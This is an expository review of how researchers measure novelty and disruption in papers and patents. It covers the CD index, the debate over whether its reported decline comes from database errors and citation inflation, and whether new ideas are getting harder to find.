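Combinations in scientific papers can be measured through their references, since papers have no technology codes or functional groups. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) did this for 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals that a paper cites, they compared how often papers cite that pair with how often they would if the references were shuffled at random. A pair that appears much more often than chance is conventional, and one that appears less often is unusual. Each paper gets two scores, one for its typical pair and one for the most unusual tenth of its pairs.

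The most successful papers had mostly very conventional pairs and a few unusual ones. About 9 per cent of these papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent, nearly twice the average rate. Papers full of unusual pairs did no better than average. Uzzi and colleagues' results suggest that the best approach is to combine mostly familiar ideas with a few from elsewhere, which is similar to Poincaré's view that good combinations often join distant fields.

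The addition may be very small. A paper that cites 20 journals has 190 pairs of journals. If one journal is from a remote field, it forms 19 pairs with the others, exactly a tenth of the total. A biologist who cites one article on statistics could therefore look adventurous by this measure. The measure gives no credit for joining two ideas from the same journal, however different they are.

Pairs of cited journals can't reveal a new element. When Henry Round reported the yellow glow from silicon carbide in 1907, he cited nothing and asked readers to send him references to any earlier account. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no list of references either, so both papers would drop out of the data. A modern paper that overturned the main idea in its field would have references, but they could easily all be to that field's own journals, which would make the paper look thoroughly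 conventional.

### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) identified breakthroughs without a list of parts. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, they compared the wording of over nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010.

Kelly and colleagues give a term in a patent more weight if few earlier patents had used it. Their example is Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent on a motor, one of the first to contain the phrase "alternating current". The weight is the natural logarithm of the number of earlier patents divided by one more than the number that contain the term. If 10 of 380,000 earlier patents had used the phrase by 1888, its weight would be about 10.5. If 50,000 of 5 million had used it by 1990, its weight would be about 4.6. When comparing two patents, Kelly and colleagues use the weights from the date of the earlier one,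 so the phrase keeps its high weight when Tesla's patent is compared with later ones. The similarity score is 1 if two patents use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

Kelly and colleagues measure a patent's importance by dividing its total similarity to patents from the next ten years by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. Tesla's patent scores high because it resembled later patents much more than earlier ones. A 1990 General Motors patent on an alternating-current ignition system resembles both earlier and later patents, so its score is unremarkable. They then subtract the average score for each year, to allow for changes in language, and count the top 10 per cent of all patents as breakthroughs.

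Relative to population, breakthroughs cluster in three periods:

- 1870 to 1880, with the telephone, electric light and improvements to railways
- 1920 to 1935, with plastics and other chemicals
- 1985 to the end of the data, with computing, genetics and telecommunications

The first wave fits the nineteenth-century peak that Huebner and Smil found. This is useful support because Kelly and colleagues did not start from a list of famous inventions. But the later waves are hard to reconcile with the long decline that Huebner reported.

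As a check, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically important patents. On average, these ranked above 78 per cent of all patents, compared with 75 per cent in a similar ranking by citations. But pasteurization and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth. The ten-year window lowers the scores of inventions that spread slowly, and poor scans of old documents can hide similarities.

The third wave calls for the most caution. Patenting of all kinds surged after 1980, and the index counts breakthroughs per person, so it can rise just because there are more patents. If firms in a field such as software suddenly start patenting heavily, the first patents there will also seem influential, because many similar ones follow. Subtracting each year's average would also hide any increase in importance shared equally by all of that year's patents, so the index can show when outstanding patents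 were common but not whether the typical patent was getting better or worse. It also doesn't account for how much research the breakthroughs required.

### Can any of them detect a new framework?

The four measures differ in which kinds of novelty they can detect:

| Measure | New combinations | New elements | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology codes | yes, among the features examiners coded | only once the office has a code for them | no |
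| Functional groups | yes, within a molecule | yes, if new to that class of drugs | no |
| Journal pairs | between journals, but not within one | no | no |
| Patent wording | not separately from new elements | not separately from new combinations | only through later inventions |

Codes and functional groups are lists of elements, and a new framework may change what belongs on the list. The patent office constantly revised its list, and 40 per cent of the patents it granted in 1976 are now in a different main class. Lafond and Kim argue that these revisions are evidence of radical innovation, because examiners create a class only when they agree that grouping inventions together makes the whole easier to understand. They also found that patents that had changed class were cited more than others of the same age and original class. Reclassification is the most promising sign of a new framework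 in any of the data, although researchers would first have to exclude revisions that only evened out the workload. Researchers who use the current codes lose this evidence, because the office has relabelled the old patents with them.

Wording is no more reliable for identifying new conceptual frameworks. Copernicans kept the word "planet" when they stopped counting the Sun as one, and physicists still use "mass" although Einstein changed its meaning. A program that compares words would miss both changes. It would detect "oxygen" when the word first appeared, but it would detect the name of a new dye in the same way.

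Patents also leave out theories. Enrico Fermi's patents on the nuclear reactor all score highly on Kelly and colleagues' measure. Nobody would have thought of building a reactor without the discovery of fission and the theory of the nucleus, but these appeared in physics journals, so they have no score.

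## Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Scientific papers contain the theories that patents leave out. Papers and patents both cite earlier work, so researchers can apply the same citation measure to both. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption, which scores a paper or patent by whether later work that cites it also cites its references. They assumed that people stop citing earlier work when a discovery makes it obsolete.

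### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers usually collect everything published in the next five years that cites the paper, its references, or both. F is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose that of ten later papers, six cite only the original paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references. The original paper's score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A score of 1 is fully disruptive and a score of −1 is fully consolidating.

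A score can be near zero because F and B are about equal or because R is very large. If 92 papers instead of two had cited only the references, the score in the example would drop from 0.4 to 0.04, even though the same papers would have cited the original.

If a paper has no recorded references, no later paper can cite them, so B and R are zero and the formula becomes F/F. The score is undefined until someone cites the paper, and from then on it is 1, the maximum. Henry Round's note on the yellow glow, Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, and a book review cited once would all score 1.

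### The reported decline

*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) used the index to look for a long-run trend. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million American patents. About 25 million of the papers came from the Web of Science, a commercial database, and the rest from four other collections used as checks.

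Two Nobel-winning papers illustrate the scores. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to build a method for calculating how electrons are arranged, scores −0.22. Individual scores are not very precise. A later study based on another database gave Watson and Crick's paper 0.96.

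Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. The fall was steepest in the early years of each series. Scores also fell among papers in leading journals and Nobel-winning papers, so Park and colleagues doubted that an increase in poor research was the cause.

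They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed, even though the total published each year grew enormously. The average fell because the additional works mostly had low scores. More than 300 outlets covered the study, and their reports tended to focus on the average.

### Missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that most of the decline came from errors in the databases. They found that 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in Park and colleagues' public data had a disruption score of exactly 1. A fault in a plotting program had left these works out of two published charts, but they still counted towards the averages.

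Papers with the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 made up only about 4 per cent of papers, but they had a large effect on the average because most others scored close to zero. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) gives the average paper's score as 0.040. If 4.3 per cent of papers score 1, they add 0.043 to the average by themselves, so the rest must average slightly less than zero. For patents, the average is 0.123, and those that score 1 account for about two-fifths of it.

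When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents became much smaller. They argue that databases record references less completely for older documents, so the share of works that wrongly seem to have none has fallen over time. They checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

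Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) point out in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* that so many patent references are missing because the database starts in 1976 and Park and colleagues left out all citations to older patents. One patent from 1980 cites 13 others, all granted between 1958 and 1974, so it has no references in the data. A patent from 2003 cites 11 others, all recent enough to be included.

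With the older citations restored, the average score for 1980 is 0.09 instead of 0.39, and it falls to 0.05 by 2010. Macher and colleagues conclude that the missing citations produced 88 per cent of the original fall. They also deleted all citations to patents from before 1986, and then from before 1996. Each time, a similar steep fall appeared just after the new cut-off, which is strong evidence that the cut-off causes the fall.

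The citation data for recent patents have a different gap. Under a 1999 law, the patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, and inventors now cite applications as well as granted patents. By 2015, about a quarter of citations went to applications. The original study didn't count these citations, which made recent patents look more disruptive than they were. After correcting for both gaps, Macher and colleagues find that disruptiveness declined slightly until 2005 and barely changed from then until 2016. The number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. But the office granted about five times as many patents in 2016 as in 1980, so the share scoring that high probably fell.

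### The exchange in *Nature*

*Nature* published the Belgian critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after its submission, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where most of the critics work. The preprint's title called errors in the data "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the more cautious published title says they "can partially drive" it. In the university's announcement, the critics still say that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. They add that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

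Park and colleagues replied in *Nature* on the same day. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that they used the critics' data, measure, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline. In their 2025 preprint, they applied the critics' regression, which includes a yes-or-no variable for works without references, to their own original data. They found that the expected score fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

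| Method | Change for papers, 1945–2010 | Change for patents, 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Original averages | −0.48 in social sciences, −0.36 in physical sciences | −0.34 for all patents |
| Works scoring 1 removed (Holst and colleagues) | close to zero | much smaller than the original |
| Regression with a variable for missing references (Park and colleagues) | −0.082 | −0.155 |
| Citations to older patents restored (Macher and colleagues) | does not apply | −0.04 |

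Park and colleagues call the remaining fall for papers important because it is about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. A gain of 0.082 would move a typical paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how close together the scores are, since Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 above the average on a scale from −1 to 1. In their reply, Park and colleagues also stress that the trend is statistically significant, but this means little because even a tiny change would be significant with 22 million papers.

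The two results for papers don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. One is the change in the plain average score after removing works that score 1. The other is a regression estimate of how scores would have changed if the number of authors, the number of references and several other things had stayed the same. In the regression, papers from fields and years with more authors per paper score slightly higher. Teams grew over the period, so the average could have stayed nearly flat even if scores fell at any given team size.

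For patents, Macher and colleagues' estimate is better than the reply's, because the reply's yes-or-no variable corrects only for patents that lost all their references. A patent from 1985 that lost eight of its ten references would still score too high. Even the larger of these estimates is less than half the fall originally reported.

Much of the reply concerns SciSciNet, a free database that the critics used alongside the Web of Science. In SciSciNet, 23 per cent of works score 1, compared with 4 per cent in the Web of Science. SciSciNet includes news items, editorials and book reviews, and INSEAD says that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research. It also covers the humanities, where authors often put references in footnotes that databases miss.

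The 100 papers that the critics checked by hand came from SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found 48 of them in the Web of Science, which had recorded references for 45. They had excluded the other three from their study because two were not in English and one was not a research article. This is a good answer to the hand check, which shows that SciSciNet is unreliable but doesn't show how many of the 972,161 papers in the Web of Science are errors.

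The complaint about SciSciNet does not undermine the critics' main result, because the critics also removed the works that scored 1 from the original Web of Science scores, and the decline almost disappeared there too. But they couldn't tell from the public data which of those papers lacked references, so they removed all of them. If some were truly disruptive, removing them would also hide part of a real decline. The Economist reports that the critics say they have since reconstructed how Park and colleagues used the Web of Science, and that Funk says the critics did this improperly.

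Park and colleagues also argue that works without references belong in the data, since an invention with no predecessors has nothing to cite. As examples, they list several early biotechnology patents, including the one at issue in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of these works, but most of the patents they list date from the early 1980s, and many patents from that period are missing references because of the 1976 cut-off.

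The two sides also disagree about a test that shuffles who cites whom at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data, which suggests that changes in research did not cause the fall. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling hardly changes R, so any trend that R produces will appear in both the real and the shuffled data. When they removed R from the index, the real average fell while the shuffled one stayed flat.

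But the shuffled average is bound to be flat, because hardly any later paper cites both a given paper and one of its references when citations are random. B is therefore almost zero, and the score is about 1 in every year. The test shows that scientists increasingly cite papers together with their references, but not whether they do so because research has become less disruptive or because they now cite more papers overall.

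### Longer reference lists

Scientists cite more than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that this growth pushes disruption scores towards zero even if research doesn't change.

They rewrite the index as (F − B)/(F + B) divided by 1 + R/(F + B). The numerator always lies between −1 and 1, but the denominator has no upper limit. The denominator grows roughly in proportion to the length of reference lists, because longer lists give every older paper more chances to be cited. In the example of ten papers, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 1.25, so the score is 0.4. If R rises from 2 to 20, the denominator becomes 3.5 and the score falls to 0.14.

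Park and colleagues anticipated the problem in their original study. One of their corrections subtracts a paper's number of references from R. Petersen and colleagues reply that this correction is far too small, because R depends on the total number of citations in all later papers. If a paper has 30 references, and 3,000 later papers cite those references but not the paper itself, the correction changes R from 3,000 to 2,970.

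They tested their argument with a simulation in which papers cite one another by fixed rules and nobody becomes more or less inventive. When reference lists grew at the historical rate of about 1.8 per cent a year, the average disruption score fell about as much as Park and colleagues had reported. When the lists stopped growing, the fall reversed. Longer lists could therefore have produced the whole trend, but they may not have, since missing references also explain much of it.

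A comparison of real papers gives more direct evidence. From 2011 the journal *PNAS* let authors choose a longer, online-only format called *PNAS Plus*, and its editors treated both kinds of submission alike. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, those in the longer format had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the others. Team sizes and citation counts were very similar. Scores in the longer format were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap. But five years of one journal can't show how much the growth of reference lists changed scores over 65 years.

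Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references and citations. Disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, but they describe the changes over time as no larger than noise. Their data begin long after the steepest part of the reported decline. They also left out papers with fewer than ten references, to avoid editorials and errors in the records. This rule would have excluded a paper like Watson and Crick's, which had six references.

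### An inventory of 105 studies

Many studies report a decline in disruptiveness. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies and conclude that the evidence "points consistently toward decline". Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent assessment. The team started with 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known papers on disruption, two of which Funk had co-written, and added others by hand. They kept studies with data on trends in disruptiveness, including studies that found no decline.

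The 105 studies are far from independent. Twenty use the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, and seven use SciSciNet, which grew out of it. In their dispute with the critics, Park and colleagues said that SciSciNet had "severe data quality issues", but the inventory presents studies based on it as evidence that the choice of data doesn't matter. Most studies use the CD index or a close variant, so they share its problems with missing references and longer reference lists. Seven rank the most disruptive papers in medical fields such as radiology, plastic surgery and pharmacy, all for 1954 to 2014. The inventory even counts the critique by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline, because its regressions still show a small downward trend.

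Some entries in the list don't report a trend in disruptiveness, so including them depends on an inference. One finds that papers in questionable journals are less disruptive and that these journals publish a growing share of papers. Another finds that papers by very large teams are also less disruptive and make up a growing share. These results could help explain a decline, but they don't show that one occurred.

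In a study of American court cases, the average disruption score fell from 0.807 in 1800 to 0.003 in 2000. American courts had few American precedents to cite in 1800, so early cases would have scored high whether or not the judges broke with tradition. The earliest entries in any record that starts at a particular date will look unusually original, as they did in the patent data.

The list does include some better evidence. In a 2025 study of 114 million papers, Xiang Yu and colleagues find a decline in several databases after checking for works without references and for citation inflation. Other work finds that the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. That measure depends only on whether F is larger than B, so a large R can't distort it. Longer reference lists can still raise B, because an author who cites 50 works is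 more likely to include one of a paper's references than an author who cites ten.

### Evidence without citations

About ten of the 105 studies use neither citations nor patent references, and most of these are not about science or technology in general. Two analyse the same 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints. One measures the sound of *forró*, a Brazilian dance music, and finds that the most disruptive songs date from the genre's early years. Studies of car models and mobile phones compare product features. In the phone study, all four companies' most disruptive products were their first ones, which had few or no earlier products from the same company to resemble.

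Four other papers use data on firms. Two, both by James Bessen, measure how often rivals displace leading firms in American industries. Displacement became more common from 1970 until the late 1990s and fell sharply after about 2000. This pattern matches neither the steep early fall in patent scores nor the corrected series, which is nearly flat after 2005. The other two measure the entry of new firms and related signs of what Schumpeter called creative destruction. One attributes part of the decline to slower population growth. Firms may displace one another less often for many reasons, even if inventors are as original as before.

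Only one of the ten, by Donald Bowen and colleagues, directly measures invention across the whole economy. They compared the wording of American patents from 1930 to 2010 and found that patents increasingly used vocabulary that was not growing quickly. By 2010 their measure of disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. This is the best citation-free evidence of a decline, but it conflicts with the work of Kelly and colleagues, who also used patent wording and found a wave of breakthroughs after 1985. Another study in the inventory finds that a text-based measure of breakthroughs rises and falls with the economy, while the CD index declines steadily.

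Park and colleagues' original study also found that the number of different words in the titles of papers and patents fell relative to the total. Verbs such as "produce" and "form" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The change in verbs is suggestive, but language changes for many reasons. The fall in variety is weak evidence, because new words, like new patent classes, become rarer as a collection grows.

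Based on these studies, the average score of papers has probably fallen somewhat, even after the errors are corrected. Most of the fall originally reported for patents was not real. Nobody has yet separated the remaining decline from the effect of longer reference lists, so it is uncertain how much of it reflects a change in research.

### Would a lower average mean fewer new frameworks?

Even a large and real fall in the average disruption score would not show that new conceptual frameworks had become rarer. The main Web of Science data contain about 340,000 scored papers per year on average. If 100 papers a year introduced new frameworks and every one of them scored 1, they would raise the average score by only 0.0003. The average score therefore depends almost entirely on ordinary papers. It would fall if scientists published more routine work, even if the number of new frameworks stayed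 the same.

The number of highly disruptive works is more relevant, and it did not fall in Park and colleagues' study. But that count includes the works with missing references, so its stability is also uncertain. The corrected count for patents rises.

A high score also doesn't show that a paper introduced a new framework. A better laboratory method can replace older methods in people's reference lists without changing anyone's basic concepts. A paper that introduces a new framework may score low if later papers also cite the earlier work it built on. The five-year window is also too short for a framework that develops as slowly as quantum mechanics did. The data for papers begin in 1945, after relativity and quantum mechanics, so they don't cover the period that physicists in Collison and Nielsen's survey rated highest.

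Changes within a single field may be more informative. According to the inventory, Xuli Tang and colleagues found that artificial intelligence papers became steadily less disruptive from 1950 to 2014, then more disruptive as deep learning spread. One would expect this if a new approach made much of the older literature irrelevant. But Likun Cao and Xintong Cai found that American AI patents became less disruptive over roughly the past two decades, in nearly every branch of the field. Researchers may have changed their approach while companies mostly patented applications of it, or one of the two trends may be another artifact of the records.

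## Are new ideas becoming more expensive to find?

A count of breakthroughs doesn't show how much research each one took. If a country quadruples its research and still makes the same number of major inventions a year, each invention takes four times as much research as before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress with research effort in several industries and in the American economy as a whole, and concludes that research has become much less productive. Forecasters now use its estimates to judge how much automated research could add to growth.

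### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues start from a relation that many growth models share:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. If crop yields grow by 2 per cent a year with 1,000 researchers, and later at the same rate with 4,000, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

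The effective number of researchers is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by a scientist's wage. The OECD explains it as the number of scientists a budget could employ if it were all spent on hiring them. A laboratory that spends $100 million when scientists earn $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 500 people and spends the rest on equipment.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining it in 2014 took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. American crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop.

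In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs instead of calculating a growth rate. Research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and the number of new drugs per effective researcher fell by a factor of about five. They also compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of papers or clinical trials on each disease. How much this ratio fell depends heavily on whether papers or trials are the denominator. For all cancers together, years of life saved fell slightly per paper and steeply per trial.

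Across the whole economy, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues also needed evidence on individual products, because the national figure could fall if researchers had simply spread out over more products, each as easy to improve as ever. Evidence on a single product would not be enough either, because a mature product may run out of easy gains while other researchers open new fields.

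The blog Nintil rechecked the chip case with the original data. Intel spent so much on research that including it makes the fall in research productivity much steeper, and its rival AMD improved its processors more for less money. Even without Intel, research spending by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip equipment rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Wages nearly doubled, so the effective number of researchers rose about eightfold. Adjusting instead for consumer prices, which rose by about 55 per cent, would make the increase tenfold. The fall therefore doesn't depend on one company or on one way of correcting for inflation.

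The crop case is easier to dispute. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide growth by the research going on at the same time, although research takes years to have an effect and the knowledge it produces loses value. For example, a wheat variety that resists a fungus stops working when the fungus adapts, and breeders must replace it just to maintain yields. The delay doesn't affect the trend if research grows steadily, because using the effort of twenty years earlier shrinks the denominator by the same proportion every year. The loss of value is a better objection, because if much of the added research goes into maintaining old gains, progress has become more expensive but new ideas may be no harder to find.

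### Constant percentages or constant additions?

Apart from the medical cases, all these results measure progress in percentages, and a constant percentage of a growing total is a growing amount. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so engineers could double the number by adding 2,300 more. After 21 doublings, the next doubling requires adding almost five billion. If we count transistors added instead of percentages, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold over the period in which Bloom and colleagues find an 18-fold fall. Counting transistors isn't a sensible summary either, because one transistor is now worth almost nothing, but it shows that whether research productivity rose or fell depends on how we measure progress.

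Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early draft, raised the question of why proportional growth should be the benchmark. Nintil points out that if research productivity were constant in Bloom and colleagues' sense, steady growth would require a constant number of researchers. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks we should always have expected exponentially growing research to produce steady progress.

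Thomas Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If the US level in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. He fitted an additive and an exponential model to data up to 1983 and extended both to 2019. The additive model came close to actual productivity, while the exponential one predicted far too much growth. In his view, US productivity growth only appears to have slowed because economists divide a constant yearly gain by a growing total. Output per worker can still rise by increasing amounts, because higher productivity also encourages firms to invest in more capital.

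Callum Jones (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran a stricter test in *Is Growth Additive?*. They gave additive growth a starting probability of only 10 per cent, then adjusted it according to how well each rule predicted productivity ten years ahead. The American data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but since about 1980 the probability has been close to 100 per cent, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The additive rule also predicted better in nearly all of the 23 countries tested.

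This is good evidence that a constant growth rate is the wrong forecast for recent decades, but it is less decisive about whether American productivity has slowed. Philippon notes that productivity slows somewhat, even by the additive standard, in data with workers' education as a separate input.

Suppose productivity starts at 1 and rises by 0.025 a year, with a constant 100 researchers. It grows by 2.5 per cent in the first year. After 40 years productivity has reached 2, so the same addition is growth of 1.25 per cent. Research productivity has halved if we measure growth in percentages, but hasn't changed if we measure it in additions. If the number of researchers instead rises to 400 over the same period, research productivity falls to an eighth of its initial level by the first measure and a quarter by the second.

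The same arithmetic applies to Bloom and colleagues' cases:

| Case | Increase in research effort | Research productivity, in percentages | Research productivity, in additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | more than 100,000-fold rise |
| Crops, 1969–2009 | 6-fold to 24-fold | 6-fold to 24-fold fall | about 3-fold to 13-fold fall |
| US economy since the 1930s | more than 20-fold | 41-fold fall | more than 20-fold fall |

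The crop figures in the last column allow for yields being about 80 per cent higher at the end of the period, when the same percentage increase added more to yields. The last row assumes that the yearly addition to national productivity stayed constant. Additive growth can therefore explain the slowdown in growth but only about half of the fall in research productivity. The result for new drugs doesn't change, because it was already a simple count. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not solve the puzzle of research productivity.

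Both measures infer the number of new ideas from yields or productivity, which also depend on whether people use the ideas. An article in Asterisk gives the hypothetical example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and the breeders would seem to have run out of ideas. Bloom and colleagues mostly measure what Schumpeter called innovation, which is putting new ideas to use, and draw a conclusion about invention, which is coming up with them.

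### From research to patents

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how many patents firms obtained for their research and how much growth accompanied those patents. It matches patents to confidential census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021.

In their first test, Fort and colleagues measure research productivity as new patents divided by research spending, adjusted for consumer prices. This ratio rose to about 1.5 times its initial level by the mid-2010s. Among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, it ended lower than it began. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift of patenting towards smaller firms and firms outside manufacturing, which are less often listed. Their own ratio includes only firms in the official research surveys, and these firms held about 60 per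 cent of patents.

Fort and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of patents to R&D, which is the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its research rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s. A firm that doubled its research could at first expect about 20 per cent more patents, and later about 40 per cent more. These estimates are associations and may not show the effect of research itself, because a firm with a promising product may both spend more on research and patent more. Fort and colleagues reply that this bias could produce the increase only if it grew over time.

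An elasticity below 1 means that a firm gets fewer patents per dollar as it spends more on research. The rise in elasticity shows that a given percentage increase in spending raises patenting more than it used to, but it doesn't show how many patents a firm gets from a given amount of research. To measure that, Fort and colleagues estimated how average patenting changed over time after accounting for the amount of research. They made 18 estimates using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear long-term decline in only two.

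One of the two exceptions is the most obvious comparison, patents granted against R&D spending. Fort and colleagues concede that it gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find. The result may also be partly a side effect of the rising elasticity. The estimated average applies to a firm that does very little research. If patents now rise more steeply with spending, that average can fall even though large spenders get more patents than before. The 18 results are reasonable evidence against a general decline, but the count of 16 to two makes them look more conclusive than they are.

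### From patents to growth

For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. From 1977 to 1982, firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. From 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. However, the growth that patents don't account for rose until the early 1990s and then declined.

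They also divided the total sales growth of patenting firms into parts that go with patents, with employment, and with everything else:

| Five-year period | Total growth (percentage points) | Patents | Employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contribute between 1 and 4 points in every period since 1977, and just over a quarter of all growth over the forty years. The last column includes everything that affected all firms, such as recessions and changes in how easily they could use one another's ideas. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less well between firms, but they haven't tested this. Some of the missing growth may also have gone abroad, because many American firms now design products at home and make them in other countries,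 and the data include only sales by their American establishments.

Asterisk blames markets. It cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues which found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but the more productive firms stopped gaining market share from the others. It also cites an earlier version of Fort and colleagues' paper, which found that the stock market reacted less to the average new patent than before. Asterisk infers that firms were earning less from better technology, but investors would react the same way if the technology itself had become less useful. The evidence on market shares is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the value of patents.

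### What can Bloom's defenders answer?

Bloom's defenders can point out that the two papers define "research productivity" differently. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues divide a growth rate by the number of researchers. Ten new patents increase a firm's stock by 10 per cent if it already has 100, but by only 5 per cent if it has 200. Research spending in Fort and colleagues' data nearly tripled, so the growth rate of the patent stock would also have had to nearly triple to keep research productivity constant in something like Bloom and colleagues' sense. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate rose, but if it rose by less than that, productivity in this sense still fell. It may well be that firms get more patents per dollar while each percentage point of growth takes more research.

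Defenders can also say that a patent represents a smaller idea than it did before the legal changes of the 1980s. Fort and colleagues reasonably reply that citations from other firms and breakthrough patents, both measured relative to research spending, also ended higher than they began. And if patents had become trivial, their link with growth should have weakened, but it became stronger.

The hardest objection to answer, which Fort and colleagues raise themselves, is that patents cover only some ideas, and the others could be both more important for growth and harder to find. They think the steady link between patents and growth makes this less worrying, but that link comes from comparing firms with one another. A scientific theory that anyone can use, such as the quantum theory of solids, may help many firms at once, whether or not they patent anything. Much of its effect would then appear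 in the growth that firms have in common, which is the part that declined. Worse markets could explain that decline, but so could a shortage of new ideas that everyone can use.

### Major inventions

Most of Bloom and colleagues' cases are about improvements to existing technologies. Their data on chips begin in 1971, after the invention of the transistor and the integrated circuit, and so measure the cost of what Mokyr calls microinventions. Mokyr would expect research productivity to fall within chips or crops, and this is compatible with a steady supply of macroinventions. The figure for the whole economy is more relevant because it includes the effects of new technologies. It suggests that these effects did not make up for the rising cost of improving old technologies, but it doesn't show whether new technologies became rarer, had smaller effects or spread more slowly.

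In Philippon's account, the amount added to productivity each year is constant only within long periods. Using British data for the years before 1890, he finds that this amount rose at some point between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830. In the United States it rose around 1930, and Jones and colleagues estimate that it had more than tripled by 1950. Philippon connects these increases with general purpose technologies such as electricity, which many industries can use. On this account, a major invention raises the yearly gain in productivity, and later inventors maintain the new pace without exceeding it.

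Philippon found only three changes in more than three centuries, and he matched them to inventions after finding the dates. The first came before Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, so steam can't explain it. The lack of any further increase since the 1930s, despite the computer, fits Gordon's view that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century were exceptional. But the American increase came almost fifty years after Edison's power station, and with the same delay, an invention from the 1990s would not show its effect until the 2040s.

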